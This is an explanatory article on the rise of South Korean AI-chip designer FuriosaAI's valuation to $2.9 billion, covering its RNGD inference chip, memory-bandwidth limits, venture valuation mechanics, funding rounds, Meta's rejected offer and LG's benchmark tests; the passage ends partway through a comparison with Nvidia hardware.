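# How FuriosaAI's valuation quadrupled to $2.9 billion by October 2026

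## The company, its chips and how a private company is valued

FuriosaAI, a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models, announced in October 2026 that it had raised $620 million (820 billion won) in its Series D. The round valued the company at about $2.9 billion, according to the press release *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D* in Design & Reuse. Its previous valuation, from July 2025, was $735 million, about a quarter as much (Peddie, 2026, *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*).

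June Paik (also written Baek Jun-ho), the chief executive, designed memory chips at Samsung Electronics before he started the company in Seoul in 2017. By his account in TechSpot, he had the idea while recovering from a torn Achilles tendon and watching Stanford's online AI courses. Hanjoon Kim, a colleague of Paik's from Samsung, is a co-founder and the chief technology officer. According to *FuriosaAI*, a profile on Built In written by the company, there were three founding engineers, who had worked at AMD, Qualcomm and Samsung. Another 20 people from those three companies and from KAIST, a Korean science university, joined a year later, according to KED Global's *AI chip venture set to challenge Nvidia, Intel, Google* (2019).

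FuriosaAI is a "fabless" company, which means it designs chips and pays others to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes its current chip. FuriosaAI doesn't have to pay for a factory, but it still has to fund years of design work before a chip's first sale, and it competes with much larger customers for manufacturing capacity and memory.

FuriosaAI released its first chip, Warboy, in 2021. Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) describes it as Korea's first NPU for servers. NPU (neural processing unit) is the usual Korean term for an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations of AI models. The second chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), followed in 2024 and went into mass production in January 2026. The company plans to spend the Series D money on making more RNGDs, software and a third-generation chip.

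### Why running a model is often a memory problem

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model produces good output. Inference means using the finished weights to answer requests. FuriosaAI builds its RNGD chip only for inference (Dina, 2026, *FuriosaAI Series D*), whereas Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs) for both jobs. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, observed that inference GPUs had historically been scaled-down training systems. Both work at Google, which makes a competing chip. They cite projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four to six times over the next five to eight years.

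Training hardware suits the first phase of inference well and the second badly. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of a request together, and the large multiplications keep its arithmetic units busy. In the second phase, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token.

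RNGD can read 1.5 terabytes a second from memory and perform 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a model has 8 billion weights of one byte each, the chip must read 8 billion bytes to produce one token for one user, which takes about 5.3 milliseconds. The calculation needs a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 16 billion operations, which take about 0.03 milliseconds. Reading therefore takes about 170 times as long as calculating. A single user cannot get more than about 190 tokens a second this way, even if the designers add more arithmetic units.

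Operators get around this by serving many users in one batch, so that each weight is fetched once and used for all of them. But each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, and users with different texts cannot share one. The work that uses these caches stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The caches also take up memory. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, has 670 GB of weights and needs another 1 GB of cache for each user with a context of 32,000 tokens, based on figures in *BOOST* (2026).

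The 190 tokens a second above is a ceiling, and real chips can fall well short of it because they don't always reach their peak memory bandwidth during decode. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements on four Nvidia GPUs that served one request at a time with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4, a small and slow card, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the far faster H100 reached only 27%.

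High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the industry's main answer. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, with a thousand or more connections between the two. Ma and Patterson list 819 gigabytes a second for one stack of HBM3, the generation in RNGD, against 51 for an ordinary DDR5 memory module. HBM also moves roughly ten times as much data per watt. But it is hard to make, and taller stacks are harder. Its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while older standard memory became much cheaper. In 2026 the price of every kind of memory surged.

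Power is the other constraint. Arithmetic units that sit idle during decode still draw current, and *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that in this phase a watt yields more tokens if designers use it for memory bandwidth. Data centres also have a fixed power supply, and operators cap what each rack may draw. Peddie sees the market for RNGD in these data centres, since the 180-watt, air-cooled card fits existing racks without a conversion to liquid cooling.

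### RNGD's design and main figures

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. To contract two tensors, a chip multiplies matching entries along a shared dimension and adds up the products. Matrix multiplication is the simplest common case. Most AI chips have hardware that multiplies matrices in blocks of a fixed size, so software must first split every larger operation into such blocks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in the company's technical paper, *FuriosaAI RNGD*, that this is inefficient for inference, where tensor shapes and the number of users keep changing, because large blocks go partly unfilled and small ones give little chance to reuse data the chip has fetched.

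RNGD's hardware works on the contraction as a whole. The chip has eight processing elements, each divided into 64 slices with their own small memory and arithmetic units. A configurable network can send the same data to many slices at once, or let groups of slices work separately on smaller jobs. The compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes the entire schedule in advance. Because the hardware follows this schedule exactly, the compiler can predict the time and energy that possible schedules would take and pick the best. This design reduces data movement inside the chip, but it doesn't speed up the loading of a large model's weights from HBM, which still arrive at 1.5 terabytes a second.

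FuriosaAI's product page, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*, lists 180 watts, 48 GB of HBM3, 1.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The technical paper and FuriosaAI's developer documentation give the same figures except for power, which both list as 150 watts. Measurements by Choi and colleagues explain most of the difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, total power was 181 watts, of which the chip alone drew 159. The 150-watt figure is therefore a nominal rating for the chip, and 180 watts is the better figure for a buyer's planning.

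In the same test, RNGD produced 3,265 tokens a second, about 17 times the single-user ceiling calculated above, which only batching can explain. The paper also reports that RNGD did more work per watt than two Nvidia GPUs, but the comparison used an old model, and the H100's power was assumed rather than measured.

Each card's 48 GB of memory matters as much as its speed. The weights of DeepSeek R1 would fill all but 2 GB of the memory on fourteen cards, leaving little room for anything else. Cards exchange data at 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, less than a twentieth of the speed at which each reads its own memory, so a model split across many cards loses time to data transfer. RNGD looks best suited to models that fit on one card or a few.

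### How a funding round produces a valuation

The market reprices a listed company every trading day. A private company gets a new price only when somebody buys shares, which for a start-up mostly means a funding round. In a round, the company creates new shares and agrees on a price per share with investors after weeks or months of checks and bargaining. Multiplying that price by the number of shares that existed before the round gives the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, which is the figure usually in headlines.

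An invented company shows how the two can drift apart.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Shares before the round | 8 million | 10 million |
| Price per share | $10 | $32 |
| Pre-money valuation | $80 million | $320 million |
| New shares | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Money raised | $20 million | $80 million |
| Post-money valuation | $100 million | $400 million |

The post-money valuation quadruples from $100 million to $400 million, but the share price rises only 3.2 times, because $80 million of the new valuation is cash that the new investors have just paid in. This 3.2-fold increase is the step-up, which is the new pre-money valuation ($320 million) divided by the last post-money valuation. A founder with 4 million shares goes from owning 40% of the company to 32%, which is called dilution, but the value of those shares rises from $40 million to $128 million.

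In an extreme case, the headline valuation can rise without anyone gaining. If the company had sold 30 million new shares at the old price of $10, its post-money valuation would also have reached $400 million, but the step-up would have been one.

The same calculation applies to FuriosaAI's July 2025 round. Wowtale (2025) reported a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won and 170 billion won of new money, for a post-money valuation of 1 trillion won, or $735 million at the exchange rate then. The new investors got 17% of the company. Financial News put the pre-money valuation for the 2026 round at around 3 trillion won, so the share price roughly tripled while the headline valuation almost quadrupled.

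Investors paid $620 million for a bit more than a fifth of FuriosaAI. The $2.9 billion valuation is what the whole company would be worth if every other share were worth what they paid for theirs.

### Preferred shares and the headline figure

That assumption is doubtful because the new shares are preferred shares, not ordinary ones. In notices to shareholders, FuriosaAI (2026) offered "Class 6" redeemable convertible preferred shares at 1,699,449 won (about $1,285) each. 전 (2026) reported a post-money valuation of about 3.8 trillion won in *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조*. Dividing that valuation by the share price implies a total of about 2.24 million shares, all valued at the Class 6 price.

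Holders of such shares are paid any dividends first and can convert the shares into ordinary shares or, under set conditions, sell them back to the company. These shares have been the default instrument of Korean venture capital for more than 25 years, according to a report in the Korean business newspaper Money Today (2026) on a move to end the practice. Investors rarely use the right to sell back, because Korean law allows a company to buy back the shares only out of distributable profits, which start-ups seldom have (ECGI, *Redemption Rights Beyond Enforceability*). FuriosaAI was still making losses in June 2026.

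Other protections are stronger. Some contracts provide for repricing, which Money Today (2026) lists among the complaints of Korean founders. If a later round values the company lower, the earlier investors' conversion price also falls, so each of their preferred shares converts into a larger number of ordinary shares. Many contracts also let the investors take their money out first if someone buys the company.

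Suppose the second-round investors in the invented company have that last right, and a buyer then pays only $100 million for the whole business. The investors take back their $80 million, or $32 a share. The other 10 million shares split the remaining $20 million and get $2 each. Because this could happen, an ordinary share must be worth less than $32 on the day of the round. If it is worth $24, the company is worth $320 million, and the headline valuation of $400 million is 25% too high.

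Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, made this correction for 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They valued each class of share separately, using the terms in legal filings. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than 100% above. By their estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The terms that caused the overstatement included guaranteed returns if the company lists on a stock exchange, the right to veto a listing at a low price, and the right to be repaid before all other investors.

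It would be wrong to apply the same 48% reduction to FuriosaAI, because the sample is American and several years old, and the correction depends on the exact terms of the shares. FuriosaAI's notices give the class, number and price of the new shares but none of the protections that come with them. Even so, it is fairly safe to say that $2.9 billion is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of what all the shares were worth on the day.

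The rise in valuation since July 2025 is more reliable than the valuation itself. If the 2025 investors bought preferred shares on terms similar to those in 2026, both prices include a similar premium, and most of it cancels when one is divided by the other. If the 2026 investors won stronger protections, they were paying part of the higher price for those protections rather than for a better company.

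## Funding rounds from 2017 to the $735 million price of July 2025

FuriosaAI raised money in five rounds before its Series D. Only the last, the Series C bridge of July 2025, has a known valuation.

| Round | Date | Sum | Main investors | Valuation | What the company had to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2017 | Unknown | NAVER D2SF, DSC Investment, KDB Capital | Unknown | An idea and its founders |
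| Series A | Between 2017 and 2021 | Unknown | DSC Investment, probably NAVER D2SF | Unknown | Early design work |
| Series B | May 2021 | 80 billion won ($72 million) | Aion Asset Management, IMM Investment, NAVER D2SF, DSC Investment, Korea Development Bank | Unknown | A strong benchmark result from 2019 |
| Series C | Between 2021 and 2024 | Unknown | DSC Investment | Unknown | Warboy, with RNGD in development |
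| Series C bridge | July 2025 | 170 billion won ($125 million) | Korea Development Bank, Keistone Partners, PI Partners, Industrial Bank of Korea, Kakao Investment | 830 billion won pre-money, 1 trillion won ($735 million) post-money | RNGD and a first large customer for it |

### From the seed round to Series C

NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, made the first investment in FuriosaAI in 2017 through D2SF, its fund for young start-ups. FuriosaAI was still at the idea stage, and Yang Sang-hwan, the head of D2SF, recalled in ZUM News that many people had doubted whether a start-up could make AI chips. D2SF looks for start-ups whose products NAVER could use, and NAVER helped draw up the specification of FuriosaAI's first chip.

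DSC Investment, a listed Korean venture capital firm, and KDB Capital, an arm of the state-owned Korea Development Bank, also invested at the seed stage, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). DSC has joined every round since. Asia Economy's *Discovering Promising Startups Through Subsidiary Schmidt* reported that by mid-2025 DSC had invested six times and become the company's largest institutional investor. DSC made those six investments over five rounds, so at least one round probably came in instalments.

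Series A is the most obscure of the five rounds. NAVER described its 2021 investment as its second follow-on, which suggests that it made its first follow-on in Series A. Two smaller venture firms, Korea Omega and Quantum Ventures Korea, held shares before Series B, according to Buaeri's *Naver Makes Follow-up Investment in AI Semiconductor Startup 'PuriOsaAI'*, so they must have bought them at the seed stage or in Series A.

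The company's first public evidence of technical skill came in 2019, when it submitted results to MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies run the same AI models on their own hardware and publish the speeds. Fifteen organisations took part, including three start-ups, and Samsung and FuriosaAI were the only Korean entrants, according to *AI chip startup FuriosaAI wraps up $70 mn Series B round* (Kim, 2021). NAVER credited FuriosaAI with first place in image classification and object detection. MLPerf divides its results into many categories, so a first place is weak evidence of commercial promise, but it gave investors an outside measurement of a company that had no product to sell.

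The Series B round raised 80 billion won (about $72 million at the time) in May 2021. NAVER called it the largest investment in any Korean chip start-up, but converted it to $63 million, which is too low for that month's exchange rate. Aion Asset Management, a new investor, put in 14 billion won from a government policy fund under the New Deal, a state investment programme. Kim links that money to the benchmark result. IMM Investment was also new, while NAVER, DSC and Korea Development Bank invested again. FuriosaAI therefore had public funding well before its chips had any large customers.

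Paik said then that the company would launch its next-generation chip in the second half of 2022. If he meant RNGD, which FuriosaAI unveiled in August 2024, it came about two years late.

Series C falls somewhere in this gap. By then FuriosaAI had released Warboy and was designing RNGD. In June 2023 it also signed a partnership with LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory. LG (2023) announced that the laboratory would use RNGD to test commercial applications of EXAONE, its large AI model, and that FuriosaAI would take its feedback into account from design through to mass production. Series C investors could therefore point to a serious prospective customer, though LG had not yet committed to buying anything.

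### How the funding totals fit together

Published totals for FuriosaAI's early funding, some in won and some in dollars, are more consistent than they look. In July 2025 FuriosaAI said it had raised $246 million since 2017, including $125 million from the bridge round, which leaves $121 million for the four earlier rounds. The bridge round raised 170 billion won, so the company was converting at 1,360 won to the dollar. At that rate, $121 million is about 165 billion won.

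Asia Economy's *FuriosaAI Raises 170 Billion Won in Series C Bridge* also supports this, reporting that the bridge alone raised as much as all the rounds from seed through Series C combined. Data Center Dynamics gave a lower figure of about $115 million for those four rounds in March 2025, but the won was weaker then. At roughly 1,455 won to the dollar, $115 million is 167 billion won, so the two reports are almost certainly describing the same total.

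If the first four rounds raised 165 to 170 billion won and Series B accounted for 80 billion of that, the seed round, Series A and Series C together raised 85 to 90 billion won. Series C was therefore probably at most slightly larger than Series B.

KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, put the total at about 340 billion won in June 2026, Financial News reported. That is twice 170 billion won, and at 1,360 won to the dollar it equals $250 million, the other dollar total cited in 2026. The three figures differ only by rounding.

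The total hardly changed between July 2025 and June 2026, so FuriosaAI can't have sold many new shares in that period. No intermediate round at, say, $1.5 billion split the later rise into two steps. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026) still gave $735 million as the latest valuation.

### Meta's offer for the whole company

FuriosaAI opened its Series C bridge round in the second half of 2024, according to Choo's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Becomes South Korea’s Latest AI Unicorn* (2025). A bridge round extends an earlier round and funds a company until the next full one. Some investors committed long before the FuriosaAI round closed. Crit Ventures, a Korean venture firm, announced a 2 billion won investment on 3 February 2025 (Venture Square, *Crit Ventures Invests 2 Billion Won in Furiosa AI*).

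A week later Forbes reported that Meta was in talks to buy FuriosaAI and might conclude them that month. *Meta in talks to acquire Korean fabless chip startup FuriosaAI* (Kim, 2025) cites the Forbes report that Meta was one of several interested companies, and adds that FuriosaAI was then raising money at a valuation of about 800 billion won ($550 million).

Meta was spending heavily on Nvidia's processors and wanted more chips of its own. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had announced in January that it would spend up to $65 billion during 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure. The $800 million price for a chip design team was little more than 1% of that budget.

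DSC's share price surged on news of the possible sale, which also prompted an emergency forum in Korea's National Assembly. Asia Economy's *Will a 100x Jackpot Hit?* described rising hopes among the venture investors who had backed FuriosaAI. Its title gives a rough idea of how cheap the earliest shares may have been. To make 100 times their money from a sale at 1.2 trillion won, an investor would have had to buy in at a valuation of no more than 12 billion won, or about $10 million at 2017 rates. That is plausible for the seed round, but the headline is only a question, so it is weak evidence for the price.

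On 24 March 2025, Bloomberg reported that FuriosaAI had rejected an $800 million offer from Meta and would stay independent. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta’s $800 Million Offer* (2025) attributes this to one person with knowledge of the matter, who also said the talks had begun at the start of the year. The Korean news agency Yonhap, citing its own unnamed industry sources, reported that Paik had told his employees and Meta that the company would not continue the negotiations. The Korea Times carried Yonhap's account in *FuriosaAI rejects Meta's $800 mil. takeover offer* (2025).

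The Korean newspaper Maeil Business put Meta's offer at about 1.2 trillion won, some 400 billion won more than FuriosaAI's valuation at the time. McNamee, in *FuriosaAI turns down US$800m bid from Meta*, summarised the newspaper's explanation of the refusal, which was that the two sides couldn't agree on the direction of the business and its organisation after the acquisition. By this account, price was not the obstacle, although the newspaper's source mentioned some debate about it inside FuriosaAI.

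The disagreement over "direction" may have been about who the chips were for. Meta wanted them for its own data centres, while FuriosaAI had spent seven years preparing to sell them to anyone. Under Meta, it might well have had to give up outside customers and become an internal design department. This is a guess, because none of the people quoted explained what "direction" meant.

The existence of the offer, its size and the reasons for refusing it were all reported from unnamed sources. In February 2025, a FuriosaAI spokesperson told Korea JoongAng Daily that the company was "reviewing various forms of strategic partnerships" and had decided nothing (*Meta reportedly in talks to acquire Korean AI chip startup FuriosaAI*, 2025). In March, Meta and FuriosaAI both declined to comment to Bloomberg.

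The refusal is close to certain, since Paik reportedly announced it to the whole staff and FuriosaAI did stay independent. The price is also fairly well supported, because at the exchange rate of early 2025, $800 million was about 1.16 trillion won, which rounds to the Korean figure. But the two numbers may come from the same person. A headline price can also include payments to employees who agree to stay, in which case the shareholders would have received less.

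The reason given for the refusal is the least well-supported part of the account. Verdict attributes the explanation about direction and organisation to Bloomberg, but its wording is almost the same as Maeil Business's, so the explanation may have only one origin. People close to a company about to raise money also have an interest in saying that it refused a takeover on principle rather than because the offer was too low.

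### The bridge round and the basis of the $735 million

On 31 July 2025, FuriosaAI announced that it had closed the bridge round. The largest investor that the company named was Korea Development Bank, which invested 30 billion won ($22 million). Two private equity firms, Keistone Partners and PI Partners, invested 20 billion won and 13.2 billion won respectively. Industrial Bank of Korea invested 10 billion won, and two of its affiliates invested another 11 billion won between them. The Eugene-Growth Finance fund contributed 11.6 billion won, Daesung Private Equity 5 billion, and Kakao Investment, which belongs to the Korean internet company Kakao, 3 billion.

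The state-controlled Korea Development Bank and Industrial Bank of Korea, together with those affiliates, supplied 51 billion won, or 30% of the round. Private equity firms supplied 40 billion won. Wowtale pointed out that such firms usually avoid young companies with high technical risk, and FuriosaAI presented their investment as a sign that it was no longer such a company.

The named investors put in about 104 billion won. The remaining 66 billion came from some 30 others, an average of a little over 2 billion won ($1.6 million) each, so Crit's investment was typical. Neither Wowtale nor Asia Economy names a lead investor, who in many rounds negotiates the price for the others. Investors who put in 2 billion won each had little power to bargain, and most probably accepted a price that FuriosaAI had already agreed with the first to join.

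Investors were paying for RNGD and its successors, because the existing business was tiny. Asia Business Outlook reported 2024 revenue of $2.3 million, down 18.3% from 2023, and a net loss of $109 million. The $735 million valuation was about 320 times that revenue. The loss looks too large for a company that had raised only about $121 million in seven years before the bridge round, and some of it may be a non-cash accounting charge. Under international accounting rules, redeemable convertible preferred shares can count as debt, in which case the company books a loss when their value rises.

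FuriosaAI planned to spend the new money on mass production of RNGD and on early work on its third-generation chip. Asia Economy reported that the company had to secure cards in advance because large customers would need many at once. RNGD had just passed LG's tests, and LG AI Research had adopted it earlier that month.

In its English announcement, FuriosaAI described itself as "currently valued at $735 million" without specifying whether this included the new money. At the company's own rate of 1,360 won to the dollar, $735 million is 999.6 billion won, which matches the post-money valuation in Korean reports, so the figure did include the new money. The pre-money valuation was about $610 million.

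The $735 million valuation was post-money, so the later rise to $2.9 billion was almost fourfold. If $735 million had been the pre-money figure, the post-money valuation would have been $860 million and the rise would have been 3.4-fold.

Exchange rates have caused further confusion, because sources give different dollar figures for the same price of 1 trillion won. KoreaTechDesk converted it at a round 1,300 won to the dollar and got $769 million. Wowtale gave $770 million, and Chen's *FuriosaAI earns unicorn recognition with Series C bridge round* gave about $720 million.

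The $735 million valuation was almost exactly 1 trillion won, the level at which a start-up counts as a "unicorn" in Korea. That threshold is lower than the $1 billion used elsewhere. The company and its investors may have chosen the size of the round partly to reach it, since selling another 30 or 40 billion won of shares at the same price was enough to raise the valuation to that level.

### Whether the starting point was low

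Meta offered $800 million for the whole company, 9% more than the $735 million at which the bridge investors valued it a few months later. The two prices were further apart than these headline figures suggest.

| | In won | In dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reported valuation during fundraising, February 2025 | About 800 billion | $550 million |
| Meta's reported offer, March 2025 | About 1.2 trillion | $800 million |
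| Bridge, pre-money, July 2025 | 830 billion | $610 million |
| Bridge, post-money, July 2025 | 1 trillion | $735 million |

The won rose by about 7% against the dollar between February and July, which raised the dollar value of the bridge round without changing the share price. In won, Meta's offer was 20% above the post-money valuation. That valuation includes 170 billion won of new cash, some or most of which FuriosaAI hadn't yet received when Meta made its offer. If it had received none, the right comparison is with the pre-money valuation, and Meta was offering 45% more per share. The actual premium was between 20% and 45%, because some investors had already paid by March but FuriosaAI was reportedly still trying to raise another 70 billion won.

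A gap of this size is weak evidence that the bridge investors got a bargain. Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20 to 40% above the market price because they gain control and can use the business in ways that a small shareholder can't. Meta would have got a chip team and perhaps a cheaper substitute for some of its Nvidia processors, while Crit Ventures invested 2 billion won for a small holding that it couldn't easily sell.

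In February 2025, Asia Economy reported a view among Korean investors that FuriosaAI could be worth around 1 trillion won once it listed. The July 2025 bridge round valued the company at the same figure, so a buyer who shared that view had no reason to think the shares were underpriced.

The timing is better evidence that the starting point was low. FuriosaAI was already raising money at about 800 billion won in February, before LG had chosen RNGD and before Meta's $800 million offer was reported. By the end of July both had happened, yet the pre-money valuation was 830 billion won, less than 4% higher. The valuation announced in July 2025 was most likely a price that FuriosaAI had agreed with its first bridge investors in late 2024 or early 2025 and roughly kept for everyone who joined later.

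Choo also reported that investors wanted more shares than the company was offering. That is what one would expect if the price had stayed fixed while the news improved, though start-ups often say this about their rounds and it would mean little by itself. Companies don't always raise the price when demand is high, since reopening the terms would delay the money and annoy investors who had already committed. FuriosaAI needed the money soon to pay for mass production.

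Two months later, investors in Rebellions, FuriosaAI's closest Korean rival, agreed to a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025). The two companies differ too much for this to establish FuriosaAI's value, but it makes it likely that new investors starting negotiations with FuriosaAI that autumn would have had to accept a valuation above $735 million.

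The low starting price can explain only part of the later rise, though. Series D investors paid about three times the bridge price per share, which was still between 2.1 and 2.5 times what Meta had offered for full control.

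## LG's tests of the RNGD chip and its decision to buy

On 22 July 2025, nine days before the bridge round closed, FuriosaAI announced that LG AI Research had adopted RNGD to run its EXAONE language models. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Gets a Rival* called it FuriosaAI's first major commercial contract. The two companies had been partners since June 2023, but LG could not test real chips until FuriosaAI began sending samples in autumn 2024. The tests lasted about eight months according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE Adopts FuriosaAI Chip, Signals Shift from GPU*, or seven according to Outlook Business, citing a Bloomberg report.

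### What LG measured

FuriosaAI, the seller, has given the fullest account of the tests. It says LG installed the cards in its data centre at Koreit Tower and ran two versions of EXAONE 3.5, with 7.8 billion and 32 billion weights. LG tried each version with context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Engineers from both companies started with a single card and worked up to servers with eight.

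FuriosaAI published speeds only for the larger model, running on four cards and serving a single user (a batch size of one). RNGD produced 60 tokens a second with the short context and 50 with the long one. Each token took about 3.3 milliseconds longer with the long context, as expected when the chip has a longer key-value cache to read.

These speeds are comfortably faster than people read but well below the limit set by the memory. Four cards together can read 6 terabytes a second. If each weight took one byte, they could fetch all 32 billion in 5.3 milliseconds and produce about 188 tokens a second, so LG got roughly a third of the maximum. With two bytes per weight, the maximum would be 94 tokens a second, and LG got almost two thirds of that. The announcement doesn't give the number format, though FuriosaAI's *EXAONE 4.0*, a guide to running the next version of the model, uses one byte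 per weight on four cards. Passing intermediate results between the cards probably took some of the lost time.

### How to read the 2.25 figure

In LG's main test result, RNGD delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of LG's GPU system. Performance per watt is tokens per second divided by power, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the chip's speed or power use. RNGD could have matched the GPUs' speed on 44% of their power, or run at three quarters of their speed on a third of their power.

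FuriosaAI also said that a rack of RNGD servers produced 3.75 times as many tokens as a GPU rack with the same power limit. If both racks used all their power, this figure would match RNGD's 2.25-fold advantage per watt. The most likely reason for the difference is that a rack holds only whole servers. Suppose a GPU server draws 9 kilowatts, and an RNGD server draws 3 kilowatts and is three quarters as fast. A 15-kilowatt rack then has room for one GPU server, with 6 kilowatts left over, or five RNGD servers. The RNGD rack produces 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 times as many tokens, although each server's advantage per watt is 2.25. The 9-kilowatt figure is hypothetical because FuriosaAI did not publish the power of LG's GPU system. FuriosaAI's *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference* gives the rack figure as 3.5 instead of 3.75.

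The announcement did not name the GPU, but a customer story about LG on FuriosaAI's current product page lists power efficiency 2.3 times that of Nvidia's A100. This is almost certainly the same result, since 2.25 rounds to 2.3. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and had released two newer generations, Hopper and Blackwell, by the time LG chose RNGD.

LG had a sensible reason to compare RNGD with the A100, since it probably already had A100s. Digital Today's *LG AI Research K-EXAONE proprietary AI model tops benchmark* reports that K-EXAONE, a later and much larger model, runs on A100-class GPUs. The test showed LG how RNGD compared with its existing equipment. The A100 is a poor guide for investors, who would want to know how RNGD compared with what a customer could buy instead.

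FuriosaAI's earlier claims also show that such ratios depend only loosely on the GPU's age. In December 2024 it claimed 50% better power efficiency than the A100, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lecture at Seoul National University AI Semiconductor Forum on the 3rd*. The same month, Chen put its advantage over the newer H100 at 100% in *South Korea's FuriosaAI takes on global AI chip race with 'RNGD'*. A chip would normally have a smaller lead over the better GPU, so the two comparisons must have used different workloads or settings.

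### Batch size and response time

Performance per watt depends most on how many users are served at once. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs its own benchmarks of AI chips, compares a large batch of users to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow, and a small batch to a race car. The table sets LG's single-user result beside FuriosaAI's later results for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model the same size as the one LG tested. All the results are for four cards, and the last column assumes they draw 1.5 kilowatts, half the power of an eight-card server.

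| Users at once | Model | Tokens/s in total | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EXAONE 3.5 32B | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 32 | Qwen3-32B | about 1,100 | 34 | 730 |
| 64 | Qwen3-32B | about 1,500 | 23 | 1,000 |

The same hardware does about 25 times as much work per kilowatt with 64 users as with one. The true factor is somewhat smaller, because the software had improved by the time of the 64-user test and a card serving one user draws less than its full power. Different chips gain different amounts from batching, so the ratio between two chips' work per kilowatt changes with the number of users. A single-user test tends to put a big GPU at a disadvantage because most of its arithmetic units sit idle. FuriosaAI did not give the batch size behind the 2.25 figure.

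Operators therefore set a minimum speed per user and count how many users a machine can serve at that speed. This makes sense commercially, but it can turn a small difference between machines into a very large one. FuriosaAI's *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026) describes a software update that raised throughput at 32 users by 47%, from about 750 to 1,100 tokens a second. Each user's speed rose from 23 to 34 tokens a second. With a minimum of 30, the old software was too slow at 32 users and could serve only 5.8 on average, while the new software could serve 47.5. FuriosaAI advertised this as an 8.2-fold increase in capacity.

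### The objection about newer GPUs

Nvidia's efficiency has improved so quickly that RNGD's 2.25-fold lead over the A100 may not indicate how it compares with Nvidia's current products. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the Hopper generation, which replaced the A100. Even a sixth of that gain would cancel RNGD's lead. Nvidia also reports that Vera Rubin, its next generation, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300.

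Nvidia measured those gains on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model so large that it has to be spread over many GPUs, which is where fast links between GPUs help most. A 32-billion-weight EXAONE model fits on one large GPU and would benefit much less. The objection is strongest for the largest models, which RNGD is poorly suited to anyway. Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, similarly thought that RNGD had "scored in its niche area" and was no threat to Nvidia, according to TechTarget's *FuriosaAI to fuel LG Exaone LLM*.

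FuriosaAI replies that most data centres could not house Nvidia's best machines. According to its *Introducing Furiosa NXT RNGD Server*, more than 80% of data centres are air-cooled and supply 8 kilowatts or less to each rack. Two eight-card RNGD servers fit within that limit, but a single Nvidia DGX H100 server does not, because it can draw more than 10 kilowatts, according to TechRadar's *Korean startup backed by LG unveils AI server*.

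This argument is good for selling to a bank or hospital that has to keep its data in an old building, but weaker for a company that can rent computing from a newer site. Older data centres also make up a smaller share of spending than of sites, since the big AI companies put most of their money into new buildings. Nvidia also sells air-cooled cards, and in 2026 FuriosaAI began to compare RNGD with one of them.

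### Twice as many users per kilowatt

Around the time of the Series D, FuriosaAI claimed that RNGD matched the throughput of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 card for card and served twice as many users per kilowatt. Rojas (2026), in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*, cautioned that these were the company's own figures and that the Nvidia card is a workstation-class part, not one of Nvidia's top data-centre accelerators. FuriosaAI said it chose the card because customers running models of about 32 billion weights considered this class the best value. The RTX PRO 6000 is a much fairer comparison than the A100 because it belongs to the Blackwell generation and a buyer in 2026 could have chosen it.

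The claim comes from the April 2026 test that also produced the 8.2-fold figure. FuriosaAI ran Qwen3-32B on four cards of each kind and reported that RNGD served 1.8, 1.9 and 2 times as many users per kilowatt at minimum speeds of 20, 30 and 40 tokens a second. Almost all of this lead came from RNGD's lower power use. At 30 tokens a second, an eight-card RNGD server handled about 95 users and the Nvidia server about 94, but FuriosaAI put the RNGD server's power at 3 kilowatts and the Nvidia server's at 6.6. These numbers give a ratio of 2.2, higher than the 1.9 FuriosaAI reported.

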